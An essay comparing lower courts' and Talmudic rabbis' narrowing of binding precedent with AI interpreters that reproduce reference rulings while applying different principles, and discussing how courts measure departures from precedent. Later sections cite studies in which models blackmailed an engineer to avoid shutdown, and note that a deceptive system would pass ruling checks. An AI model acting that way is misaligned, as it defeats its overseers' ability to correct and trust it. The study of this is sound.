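In the United States, lower courts must follow Supreme Court precedent. In October 2016 the Supreme Court reversed a lower court and reminded it that "it is this Court's prerogative alone to overrule one of its precedents". A few days later Richard Re, who defends narrowing by the Supreme Court, argued in SCOTUSblog's *When lower courts don't follow Supreme Court precedent* that this picture is too simple. He wrote that lower courts often narrow the Supreme Court's decisions, a practice he calls "narrowing from below", and that they are often right to do so.

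Re's defence of narrowing by the Supreme Court depended on that court's power to overrule. Lower courts lack this power, so he needs a different argument for them. In *Narrowing Supreme Court Precedent from Below*, Re (2016) finds recent examples of lower courts narrowing precedent in the appeals courts' decisions on police searches, gun control and campaign finance.

The example on searches is the most favourable to the practice. A 1973 decision let the police search anyone they lawfully arrested, under a rule with hardly any exceptions. Forty years later, most people carried a phone that held much of their private lives. Some lower courts held that the 1973 rule did not cover phones, although there was a strong argument that, on its best reading, it did. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court agreed that the police generally need a warrant to search a phone. Re reports that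 the Court criticised the lower courts that had applied the old rule mechanically and praised those that had stretched the case law to update it.

The example on guns has turned out differently. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) the Supreme Court struck down a handgun ban, and a dissenting justice feared that many other gun laws would fall too. Few did, because lower courts read the decision narrowly. Federal judge Alice Batchelder cited Re's paper to describe what she and her colleagues on other courts had done. In *Bruen* (2022) the Supreme Court rejected the two-step test that most appeals courts had built on *Heller*, calling it "one step too many". By then the lower courts' version of the right had governed most gun cases for over a decade.

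Re is most troubled by the example of the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. *Boumediene* gave them the right to challenge their detention, but left the details mostly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Several of its judges openly criticised the decision while reading it narrowly, and the law professor Janet Cooper Alexander argued that they had "effectively overruled" it. Re makes the milder claim that the judges resolved *Boumediene*'s ambiguities against the prisoners without contradicting anything clear in the decision.

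Re argues that a lower court is generally no more entitled to narrow a clear precedent than to overrule it. When a precedent is unclear, he thinks the Supreme Court has in effect delegated some of the choice to lower courts, which may lean towards their own view of the law as long as their reading of the precedent is reasonable. People who might be affected know that relying on an unclear decision is risky. The Supreme Court also learns from the results, as it could from the phone cases, and it can end the delegation by writing a clear rule.

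An obvious weakness is that the judges who want to narrow a precedent also decide whether it is unclear, and a determined judge can find some ambiguity in almost every decision. Re also infers the delegation from the lack of clarity, but a court may write unclearly because its members could not agree on anything clearer. Re says the Washington judges' conduct is acceptable only on some theories of precedent. If a lower court's task is to predict what the Supreme Court wants, the judges may have been right, since the Court did not intervene. If the Court's decisions bind even when they are mistaken, the judges were wrong to narrow *Boumediene* out of disagreement with it.

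Curtis Bradley and Tara Leigh Grove, two American law professors, object more broadly. They argue that on any theory that treats Supreme Court decisions as law, a lower court should at least try to give a decision its best reading. This would rule out narrowing from below, at least when judges do it knowingly. But they accept that judges will often disagree about the best reading, especially after the Court itself has backed away from a decision.

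### What lower courts do with a precedent in disfavour

Bradley and Grove (2025) tested how lower courts behave when the Supreme Court seems to have turned against its own precedent. One of their subjects is the test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). To decide whether a government had unlawfully supported religion, judges applying the test looked at the purpose and effect of the government's action and at its entanglement with religious bodies. Justices attacked *Lemon* for decades. In 1993 Justice Antonin Scalia compared it to a ghoul in a horror film that keeps sitting up in its grave, and counted five sitting justices who had rejected it in their own opinions. The majority answered that "there is a proper way to inter an established decision" and that nobody had yet done it.

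Bradley and Grove sampled every fifth case from a list of 366 appeals court decisions. They found that judges kept applying *Lemon* steadily from the 1970s until 2022, with little difference between Democratic and Republican appointees. One appeals court explained in 2009 that the Supreme Court might be free to ignore *Lemon* but "this court is not".

Some appeals courts began to add up the votes only after 2019, when a majority of the justices criticised the *Lemon* test in several separate opinions. One court wrote, "Lemon is dead. Well, sort of," and stopped using the test for religious monuments. Another, in a case about a football coach who prayed on the field, still relied on the version of the test that asks whether the government seems to endorse a religion. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2022, saying that it had "long ago abandoned" *Lemon*, and so in effect faulted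 the lower judges for obeying a precedent it had never overruled. Bradley and Grove's figures are hard to reconcile with the Court's claim, and three dissenting justices thought that the Court was overruling *Lemon* for the first time.

Their other large sample concerns *Bivens*, the 1971 decision that allowed a man to sue federal agents for damages. Out of 1,610 appeals court decisions, they sampled one in ten of those up to 2014 and one in five of the later ones. Until the mid-1990s courts heard few of these claims and accepted a good share of them. Over the next twenty years the number of cases rose sharply and the success rate fell, and judges often rejected claims on other grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether *Bivens* applied. After the Supreme Court tightened the test in 2017, the numbers of cases and successful claims both dropped. In 2011 and 2016 one prisoner,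 Charles Mack, persuaded the same appeals court that he could sue prison officers for retaliating against him for complaining. In 2020 that court rejected the same claim because of the new test.

Even then the lower courts disagreed about how much of *Bivens* was left. The agents in the original case had searched the plaintiff's home, handcuffed him in front of his family and strip-searched him. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim by a man whom a federal agent had threatened with a gun in a parking lot, partly because the agent had not handcuffed him in front of his family. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit let a man sue an agent who had allegedly pushed him down and punched him in a hotel lobby, and called the differences between a hotel and a home trivial. Both panels were applying the Supreme Court's 2017 opinion. The Fifth Circuit had in effect confined *Bivens* to its facts, which Scalia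 had urged in 2001 but the Court had not openly done.

Bradley and Grove conclude that lower courts generally try to follow the Supreme Court's decisions and rarely try to predict its next one. They advise judges to read a precedent more narrowly only when binding decisions have narrowed or criticised it, and to disregard the Court's silence, changes of method and the views of individual justices. Re would let lower courts use some informal signals, such as emergency orders, to resolve ambiguities, though generally only if a majority of the justices sent them deliberately. A lower court that follows the formal precedent can still be overridden by the Supreme Court, as the appeals court was in Rebecca Slaughter's case.

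Devins and Klein studied federal trial judges over an eighty-year period. For the first fifty years, these judges were not notably deferential to higher courts and regularly assessed for themselves how far a higher court's precedent reached. By the end of the period, they rarely distinguished, limited or criticised such precedents. They were barred from overruling higher courts throughout the period, so that ban does not explain why narrowing became rare.

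### The okimta

The Talmud is built around the Mishnah, a collection of legal rulings that rabbis known as *tannaim* had completed by about 200 CE. The rabbis of the next three centuries, the *amoraim*, discussed these rulings in the part of the Talmud called the Gemara. An amora whose opinion was shown to conflict with the Mishnah or another text of the tannaim ordinarily had to find a tanna who agreed with him, reinterpret the text or give up his opinion.

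Nobody knows exactly where this rule came from. The medieval jurist Maimonides held that a later high court may revoke an earlier one's interpretation of Scripture. In the sixteenth century Joseph Karo asked why, then, the amoraim could not contradict the tannaim. He suggested that later generations had agreed, once the Mishnah was complete, not to dispute it. Bazak (2023), in *The Plain Meaning of the Mishna and Its Interpretation in the Gemara*, accepts this but notes that rabbinic literature contains no trace of such a decision. He concludes that the rule was formal and stopped the amoraim from calling a text of the tannaim wrong, but left them free to limit the situations it covered. A reading that limits a ruling this way is called an *okimta*.

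Under one ruling in the Mishnah, when two people collide in the street and injure each other, neither owes the other anything, whether both were running or one was running and the other walking. Another tanna thought that a runner should pay a walker, and the amoraim preferred his view. Although the ruling doesn't mention Friday, they read it as applying to Friday at twilight, when people hurry home before the Sabbath and are entitled to run. On any other day, the runner pays.

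Bazak's other examples are more strained. The Mishnah makes two pairs of witnesses liable if one pair and then the other falsely swear that they know nothing about a claim. The amoraim assumed that the first pair could not be liable while another pair could still testify. They therefore supposed that the second pair had been related through their wives, which disqualified them, and that the wives were dying. In another case, a text of the tannaim condemned a way of bowing during a blessing, but the amora Rava had seen his teachers bow that way. The rabbis decided that the text was about a different blessing, in the grace after meals. This goes beyond narrowing because it moves the ruling to another subject.

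The technique had limits. According to Bazak, the Gemara contains hundreds of cases in which the rabbis could find no plausible okimta and the amora's opinion fell. They also rejected some readings as absurd. The Mishnah holds a poor man liable for breaking the Sabbath if he stands outside a house and puts something into the hand of the householder inside. The amoraim thought an object had to move between surfaces at least four handbreadths square, and a hand is smaller than that. Rabbi Abbahu proposed that the hand was close enough to the ground to count as the ground. But the poor man was standing, so others suggested that he was bending down, or was in a pit, or was a dwarf. Rava objected, "Does the Tanna trouble to inform us of all these?!" The medieval commentator Rashi explained that a teacher who wanted to state the general law would have chosen a normal example. Rava instead held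 that a person's hand counts as a surface of the required size, which left the Mishnah's ruling intact in ordinary cases.

Many rabbinic scholars deny that every okimta is a disguised disagreement. In the last lecture of Yeshivat Har Etzion's series (2023), Bazak accepts that an okimta sometimes gives the amoraim's straightforward understanding of a text, often because the text is difficult. One example in the series is a ruling on how to divide a dead man's estate among three widows, which the amoraim explained with two complicated okimtot because they could not otherwise make sense of the figures.

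A more general defence starts from the way the Mishnah is written. Moscovitz's *Talmudic Reasoning* begins its history of rabbinic concepts with the tannaim's habit of stating law through particular cases. If a ruling is an example, its readers have to work out which general law it illustrates. On this view, an okimta describes the conditions under which that law appears without interference, much as a physicist might imagine a surface without friction. The ruling about the runners would then mean that people who are entitled to run do not owe each other damages, with Friday evening as one time when they have that right. This explanation works well for the runners but much less well for the dying wives.

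Rabbi Shlomo Fischer, whom Bazak quotes, argues, to the contrary, that the amoraim knew that "the truth is with them" and proposed forced readings only because they were forbidden to disagree. He adds that Maimonides usually left okimtot out of his code, while other medieval authorities accepted them as law. Maimonides could leave them out because the amoraim had limited the Mishnah's rulings without changing its words, so a later reader could still recover the plain meaning.

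### The rebellious son

The rabbis used a similar method on Scripture, which they could not amend at all. Under Deuteronomy 21, parents may bring a stubborn and rebellious son, a glutton and a drunkard, before the elders, and the men of the town must stone him to death. The rabbis limited this law by reading its words with extreme exactness. The translation in *Sanhedrin 71* shows how they derived some of the conditions:

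| Words in the law | What the rabbis required |
|---|---|
| His parents "lay hold on him" | Neither parent has lost a hand or fingers |
| They "bring him out" | Neither is lame |
| They "say" | Neither is mute |
| "This our son" | Neither is blind |
| He will not obey "our voice" | Neither is deaf |

The son must also steal from his father, and must eat meat and drink wine on somebody else's property. Both parents must want the trial, and a court must already have warned and flogged him for an earlier offence. Rabbi Judah added that since the parents speak of one voice, they must have identical voices, and therefore also the same appearance and height.

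The Gemara quotes a text which concludes that there has never been a rebellious son and never will be, and that the law exists so that people may study it and be rewarded. The rabbis suggested that this was the view of Rabbi Judah, or of Rabbi Simeon, who asked whether parents would really have a boy stoned for eating some meat and drinking some wine. Rabbi Jonathan disagreed, saying of a rebellious son, "I saw him and sat on his grave."

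This is the reverse of confining a case to its facts, since the rabbis gave up every result but could keep the principle. Sefaria's *Introductions to the Babylonian Talmud, Sanhedrin, Summary of Perek VIII*, connects the law to the idea that a court may act to prevent a crime, which also underlies the rule that a bystander may kill a pursuer to save his victim.

Scholars disagree about the rabbis' motives. The Center for Modern Torah Leadership recalls the philosopher Moshe Halbertal arguing that moral outrage led the rabbis to an implausible reading that took the law out of use. Posen Library's *Bavli Sanhedrin* likewise attributes a moral objection to one of the sages, but notes that the law could no longer be carried out in the rabbis' time, so nobody's life depended on their reading. The Center itself thinks the rabbis agreed that courts should practically never apply the law, but disagreed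 about whether anyone could declare in advance that a commandment would never apply. It adds that Maimonides ruled against Rabbi Judah's condition and treated the law as one that a court could still enforce.

A short exchange in the Gemara bears on whether the method was sincere. After the list of disabilities, someone asks whether this proves that Scripture must always be read exactly as written. The answer is that it does not, because this verse was superfluous and its words were therefore free to teach something extra. The rabbis' refusal to apply their strictest method everywhere could support the suspicion that they had a moral motive. But their reason for reading this verse so strictly was a good one if they believed that Scripture contains no wasted words.

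### Does a ban on overruling cause narrowing?

The best evidence that interpreters narrow rulings because they cannot overrule them comes from those who disliked the rulings they limited. Reid complained about the 1898 rule in the same speech that set out his ways around it, and the judges in Washington criticised *Boumediene* while reading it narrowly. Fischer's account of the amoraim is weaker evidence of their motives, since he wrote some fifteen centuries after them.

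But courts also narrow precedents they are free to overrule, as the US Supreme Court did with *Miranda*, and the British judges sometimes overruled a decision without mentioning their power to do so. Judges who could overrule may narrow instead to avoid attention or to keep a majority together. A ban on overruling also doesn't always lead to narrowing. Most of the appeals judges in Bradley and Grove's sample applied *Lemon* even while justices ridiculed it, and the amoraim gave up their own opinions in hundreds of disputes.

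One possible explanation is that judges have less need to narrow a bad precedent when someone else can remove it. Viscount Simon could tell critics of the House of Lords to go to Parliament, and an American trial judge can apply a rule she dislikes and leave the losing party to appeal. The amoraim had no higher authority to ask. Rabbi Elchanan Wasserman, a twentieth-century scholar whom Bazak discusses, thought that only another general gathering of the sages could have reopened the Mishnah, and that none met until the Talmud was complete. This may be why the okimta became a routine tool. The explanation fits all three histories, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot test it.

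The cases are also famous because a judge narrowed a precedent. Judges who reluctantly apply a bad rule give scholars less to write about, so narrowing looks more common than it is. Bradley and Grove avoided this problem by sampling, but they studied precedents that the Supreme Court had turned against, so a lower court that read one narrowly may have been obeying the Supreme Court. A better test would compare how often the House of Lords limited its own decisions in the decades before and after 1966. Burrows's figures don't allow this comparison because he counts overrulings and excludes distinguishing.

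An interpreter with a fixed text, fixed rulings and no legislature to appeal to would most resemble the amoraim. But the amoraim argued in front of colleagues who knew the Mishnah as well as they did, and when one of them had to suppose that a case involved a dwarf to save his theory, another could tell him that this was absurd.

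## How an AI interpreter could match every reference ruling and still depart

The amoraim could not call a ruling of the Mishnah wrong, but they could decide what it covered. An AI interpreter that must reproduce a set of reference rulings is in a similar position. It might apply a new principle and keep the old rulings as exceptions, or adopt a different principle that gives the same results in those cases. Either way, it would match every reference ruling but decide some new cases differently from how the people who made those rulings would.

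### Four rulings about a well

Suppose forty households settle on a dry island with one well. Their charter says, "The well serves every household." In the early years the founders decide four disputes, each time reasoning that a household may draw as much water as it likes, for any purpose, as long as no other household runs short.

| Dispute | Water in the well | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Amina waters her vegetables | Plenty | Allowed |
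| Bruno brews beer to sell | Plenty | Allowed |
| Chiara fills a swimming pool | Low, and neighbours run short | Forbidden |
| David washes his yacht | Low, and neighbours run short | Forbidden |

The founders then appoint an AI interpreter and make these four their reference rulings. Suppose the system concludes that the charter entitles each household to whatever it can pump. Chiara and David would win under that principle, so the system adds a rule that nobody may fill a swimming pool or wash a yacht when the well is low. It has then kept the results of the rulings but rejected their reason, as a court does when it confines a precedent to its facts.

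Another system might need no exceptions. It reads "serves" as "meets the needs of", so it allows water for growing food or earning a living and forbids it for pleasure. Amina and Bruno win, and Chiara and David lose.

One dry summer Elif irrigates a field of melons for export, and her neighbours run out of water. The founders' principle plainly forbids this. But the system that keeps exceptions allows it, because Elif can pump the water and a melon field is neither a pool nor a yacht. The system that asks about needs also allows it, because melons are how she earns her living. Other new cases divide the two systems:

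| New case | Founders' principle | Whatever you can pump, with exceptions | Needs but not pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif irrigates her melons while neighbours run short | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A hotel runs a fountain for show while neighbours run short | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A family fills a paddling pool when the well is full | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The reference rulings cannot separate the founders' principle from the one about needs, because in all four disputes water was plentiful when people used it for work and low when they used it for pleasure. No ruling covers work when the well is low or pleasure when it is full. An interpreter that looks only at the purpose and the water level can decide these two missing combinations in four ways without contradicting a ruling, and only one of the four agrees with the founders. Forty more rulings about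 swimming pools in dry summers would not eliminate any of the four, because they would repeat a combination already decided.

### Neither route requires deceit

A system can be open about keeping some rulings only as exceptions. Its designers told it to reproduce the four rulings, but by its own principles the founders got two of them wrong. Under Dworkin's argument about embedded mistakes, it should obey those two rulings without extending them to anyone else. Designers who fix the results but let the system choose its principles have given it a respectable legal argument for doing this.

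The system that considers needs may not recognize that it has departed from the charter. If its designers trained it on the four rulings, nothing in them counted against its principle, and it can sincerely cite all four in support. A system could also keep the founders' principle and still depart from the charter by finding new kinds of fact that outweigh that principle, as an interpreter could do with the size of the town in Brandt's case.

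A deceptive system would also reproduce the rulings, since failing the check would expose it. So letting Elif drain the well does not by itself show that an interpreter was hiding anything when it passed.

### Telling which differences matter

An interpreter that followed the founders' reason would notice that melons differ from a yacht, and would also see that the difference doesn't affect whether the neighbours run short. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested these two skills separately in language models, using CATO's factors for trade secret cases. Each problem paired a new case with a precedent, with four factors in each, and included a chart showing which factors supported which broader legal concerns. A conventional program computed the correct answers from fixed rules.

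In these problems, a difference is significant if it leaves a gap in the argument that nothing else fills. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent guarded its secret with locks and passwords, and the new plaintiff did not guard hers that way. Her lawyer can downplay this difference if she made the defendant sign a confidentiality agreement, because that also shows she tried to keep the secret. If she did nothing else to protect it, the difference is significant.

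The researchers gave six models 253 problems on each of three tasks. Five of the models reason in writing before they answer, and the sixth does not:

| Task | Five reasoning models | Model that answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences that weaken the precedent | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether a given difference can be emphasised or played down | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant differences | 11–34% | 0% |

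The last task is graded strictly, since one missing or extra item makes the whole answer wrong. The cases are also artificial combinations of factors from a single field of law. The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the scores probably understate what models can do at the end of 2026. The gap between the tasks is more informative than the scores. Every model could find differences between cases, but none could reliably pick out all the ones that mattered. A judge only needs to find a difference to avoid following a case that has been confined to its facts.

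Zhang and her colleagues add that ordinary legal texts may hide this weakness, because a model can appear to reason well by retrieving and adapting a solution it has already seen. An interpreter has seen its reference rulings more often than any other cases, so it could reproduce them without any of the reasoning it would need for Elif's melons.

### What moves a model's decision

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, and the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students resembled the model. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o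 followed the law in more than 90 per cent of cases and the students in 85 per cent.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a post that Claude drafted and they edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described a further experiment on the rules that decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made errors, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

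The war crimes and choice-of-law experiments don't show what principle a model would use to decide a case that its precedents leave open, so they offer only limited reassurance to anyone who wants a faithful interpreter. The war crimes experiment tested whether a model follows a precedent that bears directly on the case, which is close to testing whether it reproduces a reference ruling. The choice-of-law experiment also gave the model the governing rules.

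In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Giving them precedents or requiring reasons made little difference. That seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's result, although precedents may matter less when a written rule already answers the question. If the finding holds for newer models, changing a single instruction could replace an interpreter's whole approach to new cases.

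The most recent evidence separates the results of past cases from their facts. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, and told them to decide by the policy. The researchers chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some tries and refused in others. One was a refund request from a player who had spent three hours on a cooperative computer game when an update removed the cooperative mode. The policy guaranteed a refund only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion.

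The past cases shown with this request were near-copies of it, recorded as refusals, and the model refused the request in all six tries. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions from refusal to approval, the model approved it in all six. In one approval it wrote that the missing feature was a valid ground for a discretionary refund, "as in similar past cases". Across all 65 requests, the same change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. In a similar test with invented policies, it raised Claude Haiku 5.5's rate by 30.9 points.

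The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers showed DeepSeek past cases without their outcomes, it approved requests 26 points less often when those cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal. One possible reason is that a request looks weaker next to strong ones. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have refused, so the model was not just correcting its mistakes.

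In another run the researchers replaced the near-copies with near-copies of a different request under the same policy, and the recorded decisions moved approval by 9 points instead of 43. Some drop is proper, since the other request may raise a different question and the experiment mostly tested close calls. Still, a confined precedent behaves roughly this way, strongly influencing nearly identical cases and only weakly influencing the rest. A model that treats past results like this would reliably reproduce its reference rulings, because those are exact copies, but would take much less guidance from them in deciding about the melons.

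### The same rule in different models

Even if the founders' reason binds the interpreter, the interpreter still has to decide what it means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow one to come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and the model locked them in for their own safety. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that confinement was now doing more harm than good.

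A systematic test used 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to set out how its Claude models should behave. Five openly available models judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. On the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of them.

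The models usually read rules broadly. All of them did so for a rule about minimising existential risks, but most read a rule against toxicity and other harms more narrowly. The researchers then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and told the models how to read them, using 12 methods adapted from those that lawyers apply to statutes. This generally reduced disagreement, though how much depended on the rule and the method. But models can agree on an unfaithful reading, as five models would if they all read "serves" as "meets the needs of" and so reached the same wrong answer about Elif's melons.

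Differences between models can be much larger. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. A community could replace one of these models with the other, find that both reproduce all its reference rulings, and learn only from new disputes that it had changed its contract law.

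### Training on results and training on reasons

Designers can check an interpreter against the reference rulings, and they can also train it on those rulings and many similar cases. Anthropic's researchers tried something comparable after finding that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes their attempts to train this behavior out of older Claude models.

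The first set of about 10,000 examples, in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in, reduced misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4 only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

All these examples closely resembled the tests. The researchers then wrote a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest of the others and reduced misconduct just as much. The model trained on it also did best overall on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the tests improved the test scores but did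 not reduce misconduct on audits it had not targeted.

The advice worked only when it was good. In the last step of preparing each conversation, a Claude model rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Teaching the constitution through documents and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the researchers warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that models generalise better from later training if they first learn what their written specification contains.

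These experiments concerned misconduct, and training on legal rulings may not work the same way. But the island's founders would have similar reasons for caution. If they train the interpreter until it reproduces the four rulings, they learn less from a perfect score than they would have before the training, because the interpreter may have learned only those results. If they also train it on conversations that explain why a household should not leave its neighbours short, it has a better chance of recognising that Elif's melons pose the same problem as Chiara's pool.

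### How courts and AI interpreters differ

Courts also keep results and abandon reasons, but they do so publicly, where others can object. He and colleagues point out that higher courts review how lower courts interpret the law, that legislators leave records of what they meant, and that stare decisis limits how a judge can read the law. They compare this with constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. No separate body reviews the model's interpretations of those principles.

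Published reasons are a weaker safeguard than they seem, whether judges or models write them. Posner said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". DeepSeek, for example, explained the refund by citing a discretionary ground in the policy, but that ground had been there all along, and only the recorded outcomes of the past cases had changed. Judges' public justifications also differ from how they really decide, as Posner says, and models learn law from those justifications. The Supreme Court opinions in a model's training data therefore include many examples of how to say that a precedent still stands while declining to apply it.

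Judges were most often exposed by a colleague's dissent, and copies of one system are less likely to dissent from one another. If each of five judges has a one-in-ten chance of misreading the charter in the same way, and they err independently, a majority gets it wrong in fewer than one case in a hundred. Five copies that share every error get it wrong one time in ten, and they do so unanimously, so nobody writes a dissent to warn others. Real judges are not fully independent, since they read the same books and talk to each other. Copies of a model can also give different answers when their output is partly random, as DeepSeek did on the borderline refunds. But Katz and Zamir found far less variation among a model's decisions than among people's.

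Courts and AI interpreters also differ in turnover. Judges leave a court one at a time, and a new judge can revive a doctrine that earlier judges had cut back. A community that keeps one AI system unchanged has no new judge who might do this, and replacing the system is like replacing every judge at once.

AI systems also decide much faster than courts. The US Supreme Court took 51 years to get from *Harris* to *Vega* in narrowing *Miranda*, and lawyers, scholars and Congress had time to react after each step. An AI interpreter that relied on its own earlier decisions could take as many steps in an afternoon. By the time the islanders noticed what had happened to their well, households might have planted hundreds of fields relying on the new principle. That would give a later interpreter a good reason to keep it.

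### Could an AI interpreter be more faithful than a judge?

Some writers expect AI systems to follow a founding text more strictly than judges do. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a country founded in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored model called Judge.AI applies them and can tell people in advance how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, have to welcome this.

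Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task, would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of values indefinitely and to build institutions that competently pursue it for millions of years. Digital information can be copied and corrected without loss, so an AI interpreter need not forget, die or gradually change its mind as generations of judges do.

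The experiments give this view some support. GPT-4o followed precedent where the federal judges were swayed by sympathy, and models made no mistakes in the choice-of-law experiment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes models as "judge-like" because both judges and models draw on the structure of past decisions, which limits what they can produce. Posner objects that rigid application of the law is a fault, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. His objection concerns the quality of the justice, though, and founders who want their charter applied as they meant it may accept that rigidity.

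Preserving an interpreter exactly prevents drift but does not correct a wrong principle it held from the start. If the island's system reads the charter as protecting needs but not pleasures, a perfect copy will still let melon farmers drain the well a thousand years from now. The system may also be completely predictable, and tell Elif in the spring that she will win in the summer.

A better argument for the optimists is that the founders can make their reason binding as well as their results. A system as literal as GPT-4o seemed to be would then probably forbid the melons, since under that reason no other household may run short. It might obey more consistently than American judges, who have often found ways round a precedent's stated reasons. How far this works depends on how plainly the founders wrote. Chiara's neighbours had no water to drink, but a later household may have enough to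 drink and too little to wash with. The founders never said whether that counts as running short, so the interpreter will have to decide.

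## Detecting a departure when every past result stands

If the islanders waited for a dry summer and a field of melons to find out whether their interpreter had abandoned the founders' principle, the well would be empty by the time they knew. Researchers who study courts have a similar problem. They want to know how often judges depart from precedent, but judges seldom announce it. The researchers' methods for measuring departures offer some guidance on monitoring an AI interpreter.

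### Counting departures at the US Supreme Court

The simplest method is to count overrulings. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, looked more broadly for challenges to precedent. They searched for words such as "revisit" and "wrongly decided" in the lawyers' briefs from 628 cases that the Supreme Court heard and decided between its 2005 and 2013 terms. In 288 cases, at least one brief attacked a precedent or defended one against attack. Many briefs named several precedents, so there were 558 attacks in all.

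The Court overruled the precedent in only 22 of the 558 attacks, or 3.9 per cent. To find departures short of overruling, Epstein and colleagues used Shepard's Citations, a commercial service whose lawyers label how each new opinion treats the decisions it cites. An opinion may follow a precedent, merely cite or explain it, or treat it negatively by criticising, questioning, limiting, distinguishing or overruling it. The Court treated the precedent negatively in 154 of the attacks, or 27.6 per cent. Counting only overrulings would have missed 132 possible departures, about six in every seven.

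Even the overrulings were hard to count, because the three standard authorities disagreed about which decisions the Court had overruled. Shepard's had given neutral labels to four of the 22 overruled precedents and marked a fifth as followed. The justices disagreed too in 2009, when Justice Alito accused his colleagues of casting aside a 28-year-old rule in another recent case and Justice Stevens insisted that they had not overruled it.

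The wider count covers only precedents that somebody attacked in a brief, so it misses any that the justices narrowed without being asked. It also includes every distinction, fair or unfair.

In *The Politics of Precedent on the U.S. Supreme Court*, the political scientists Hansford and Spriggs (2006) used Shepard's labels, rather than lawyers' requests, to follow the later history of every precedent the Court set between 1946 and 1999, a total of 6,363 according to a *Book Review* by Israel (2006). Poole's review, *The Politics of Precedent on the US Supreme Court*, explains that citing a precedent was not enough to count as positive treatment. The Court had to rely on it explicitly, for example as controlling authority. Hansford and Spriggs concluded that precedent limits the justices, who need legal support for their decisions, but also helps them, because it is easier to get others to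 obey a new rule that seems to rest on old cases.

An earlier article by Spriggs and Hansford (2001), *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, offers evidence on whether narrowing leads to overruling. It found that in the 1946 to 1995 terms the Court was more likely to overrule a precedent it had already treated negatively. This is only a tendency, since *Miranda* survived a great deal of narrowing.

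Cape and Kastellec (2026), in *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, extended the data to 2023. Leaving out neutral citations, they counted 10,867 occasions since 1953 on which the Court had followed one of its precedents or treated it negatively:

| Shepard's label | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 5,254 | 48.3% |
| Distinguished | 4,908 | 45.2% |
| Criticised | 283 | 2.6% |
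| Questioned | 190 | 1.7% |
| Limited | 42 | 0.4% |
| Overruled | 190 | 1.7% |

On these figures, the Court limited its precedents 42 times in seventy years, less often than it overruled them. That is hard to believe, since the Court cut back *Miranda* alone in at least seven cases. Most of the narrowing must be among the 4,908 distinctions, mixed with thousands of fair ones. Cape and Kastellec themselves call the Shepard's labels a blunt instrument. Shepard's lawyers apply the label "distinguished" when the facts differ or the law must be applied differently, without asking whether the precedent, on its best reading, covered the new case.

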